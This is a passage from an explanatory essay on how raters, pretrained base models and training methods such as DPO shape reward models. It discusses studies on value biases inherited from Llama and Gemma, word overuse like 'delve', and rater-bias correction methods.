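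These rankings may reflect the raters' opinions less than they seem to. Suppose a reward model gives both answers to a yes-or-no question the same score, which converts to 50% each. Its alignment will be 1.0 with an evenly divided group and 0.7 with a group split 80 to 20, whichever side the majority takes. Groups whose members disagree would therefore look better represented than groups with strong shared views. Elle's results fit this pattern, so it would be useful to compare each group's rank with how evenly its responses were spread.

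Even a real leaning might not come from the labels, because a reward model may keep some leanings of the language model it was built on.

### What comes from the pretrained base

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for the influence of pretraining in ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score thousands of one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, and found that the one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

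The pattern also held for broader categories of words. Psychologists distinguish words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", from words about relationships, such as "friends" and "family". Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and relationship words lower. The effect was medium-sized, and both kinds of model ranked "love" highly. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five relationship words and no achievement words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words for Llama-based models.

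To trace the difference, Christian and colleagues went back to the language models the reward models were built on. Llama gave the achievement words relatively higher probabilities and Gemma did the same for the relationship words, both before and after instruction training. They then used the formula behind DPO to write the difference between the two language models as a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

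Training Gemma on this reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Very rare words can distort the ratio, so Christian and colleagues gave more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to use. Out of about 85,500 words and word fragments, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

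Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from the two base models, using identical data and settings. The difference appeared again and was "surprisingly durable" when they varied the source and quantity of the preference data. This is strong evidence that the base model partly determines what a reward model scores highly.

If hardly any pair in the training data compares freedom with love, the labels can do little to correct the base model's ranking of the two, even if the raters would have reversed it. This would explain why the base model has so much influence on answers to unusual one-word questions. Its influence may be smaller on ordinary requests, for which the labels include many relevant comparisons. For example, reversing about 1,000 LMArena labels substantially changed a reward model's safety judgements.

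### Does the raters' dialect explain "delve"?

Chatbots use certain words, including "delve", much more often than people do. One popular explanation is that developers hire many raters in African countries where "delve" is common in formal English, and those raters reward answers that sound like their own English. This explanation is right only if the words become more common during preference training, raters prefer them, and raters prefer them because of their dialect.

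In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. One version had only been pretrained, and the other had also gone through instruction and preference training. The pretrained version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and "underscore" 4 times, while the other version used them 51 and 125 times. The increase therefore came after pretraining. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of instruction training.

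They then made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, in which one abstract contained many more of the overused words. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 4,039 choices, and 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of these words.

That is a small preference, but training could amplify it. A 52.4% majority corresponds to a gap of about 0.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. With a penalty $\beta$ of 0.1, the best model according to these scores would have about 2.6 times the original odds of writing the favoured version. The use of "nuanced" rose more than 80-fold, so either the amplification was much stronger in practice or other parts of training contributed.

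The evidence that dialect explains the preference is weak. Juzek and Ward had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so people everywhere may share the preference. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), an earlier study, suggests that people might treat certain words as a sign of quality, which wouldn't depend on where they live. The experiment also provides no evidence about "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained it or another notorious AI word. They worried about a backlash against such words, and the earlier study had found signs that people judge "delve" differently from the others.

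Researchers could test the dialect explanation more fairly by showing the same pairs to people in Nigeria, India, Britain and the United States, and asking whether they associate any of the words with AI. If the preference is equally strong in all four countries, dialect isn't the cause.

### Keeping track of who gave each label

If a developer does store rater identifiers, training can estimate each rater's leanings separately. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add one number per rater to the usual model:

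$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \theta_k(\delta_A - \delta_B)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if an answer has an attribute the developer named in advance, such as being long, and 0 otherwise. The number $\theta_k$ is rater $k$'s bias towards that attribute. The method trains the language model on what remains after accounting for the bias.

To test the correction, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to answers and simulated 60 raters who favoured women's names. An average rater would choose an answer with a woman's name over an equally good one with a man's name about 73% of the time. The language model started out using women's and men's names equally often. After ordinary DPO, it used women's names 96% of the time, compared with about 55% with the correction. A leaning that most raters share can therefore become much stronger in the trained model.

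How much a preference grows in training depends on more than its strength in the labels. The real raters in the MultiPref dataset favoured longer answers and Markdown formatting about equally. Ordinary DPO made a small model's answers a third longer, from 289 to 385 tokens, but the share with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, within the margin of error.

Even when each label identifies its rater, the labels can't show whether raters favour an attribute out of bias or because it makes answers better. Suppose three raters have biases of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 towards long answers, and length adds nothing to quality. The labels would be the same if the biases were −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and length added 1 to an answer's quality. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels determine the differences between the raters' biases but not their overall level. The developer has to set that level, either by keeping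 the attribute as common as it was before training or by choosing a target. This leaves bias uncorrected for any attribute the developer doesn't name.

Correcting the model didn't require rater identifiers. Estimating one bias for all raters worked about as well as estimating one for each rater, because a model that isn't told who is asking can't reproduce each rater's personal taste. The separate estimates were useful for predicting how individual raters would vote.

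A model with separate parameters for each rater has none for a new person, so Parappan and Henao group the labels. They form groups from raters' reasons, an existing list of values or demographics, and the reward model learns how each group scores answers. For preference labels, they also divide the gap between two answers' scores by a group-specific number $u$. A larger $u$ means the group's choices are closer to random. But if the model can also scale a group's scores, doubling both the gaps and $u$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the labels can't show whether a group has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or weak preferences and chooses carefully.

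Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, try to find groups without using identifiers. Their method starts with many candidate reward models and puts the labels in random order. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first label, then those that also agree with the second, and so on, skipping any label that would eliminate every remaining candidate. Repeating this with new orders and slightly altered candidates produces a set of reward models, each fitting a different collection of mutually compatible labels.

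Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues learn a complete reward model for each group of raters, which can preserve information that a separate range of scores for each item loses. Suppose half of the raters like the first step of a robot's route and half like the second. If the same people like both steps, they like the whole route and everyone else likes none of it, whereas if different people like each step, everyone is partly satisfied. The range of scores for each step is the same in both cases, but the group reward models differ. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that this matters less when a chatbot's raters judge single answers.

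Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the set they search for contains the best model for each group, provided the labels have no errors. With real labels, a few careless choices could look like the values of a small group. Someone also has to decide which of the resulting reward models to use for each person.

### A controlled comparison

To measure how much the raters and their instructions affect the trained model, researchers would need to vary the raters, the instructions and the pretrained base in one experiment. Two groups of raters with different values would judge the same pairs of answers. Half of each group would give their personal opinions, and half would follow a guide. The researchers would train a separate model on each of the four sets of labels, once from Llama and once from Gemma, with the same number of labels and the same settings. They would also train models on the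 pooled labels.

People from both groups would then judge the finished models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. This would avoid relying on an AI judge whose own values might resemble those of one group. For a feature such as balance, the researchers could measure survival as

$$S = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(m_1) - \operatorname{logit}(m_2)}{\operatorname{logit}(\ell_1) - \operatorname{logit}(\ell_2)}, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

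Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the shares of each group's labels that favour the balanced answer, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the shares of balanced answers from the models trained on those labels. If the label shares are 70% and 40% and the model shares are 80% and 60%, $S$ is 0.78. A value of 0 would mean that the difference between the groups had disappeared, and a value above 1 would mean that training had amplified it. In theory, $S$ could reach $1/\beta$, which is 10 when the penalty $\beta$ is 0.1. In Ferrara and colleagues' simulation, the preference for women's names grew by a factor of about 3, measured against raters with no bias.

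The same calculation would work for instructions, by comparing labels from people in the same group who did and didn't use the guide. Measuring the base model's influence would take some test questions about features that varied in the training pairs and others about features that never did. If the trained Llama and Gemma models give similar answers to the first kind of question and different answers to the second, the labels override the base model wherever they contain relevant comparisons. If the answers differ on both kinds, the base model limits what a model can learn from any set of labels.

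The experiment also needs a baseline for chance. Researchers would split each group at random, train a model on each half, and measure how much the two models differ. They could do this now with the ratings that Ali and colleagues released. If models trained on two random halves of the women's ratings typically differ in toxicity by 0.035, then the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings is weak evidence of a gender difference.
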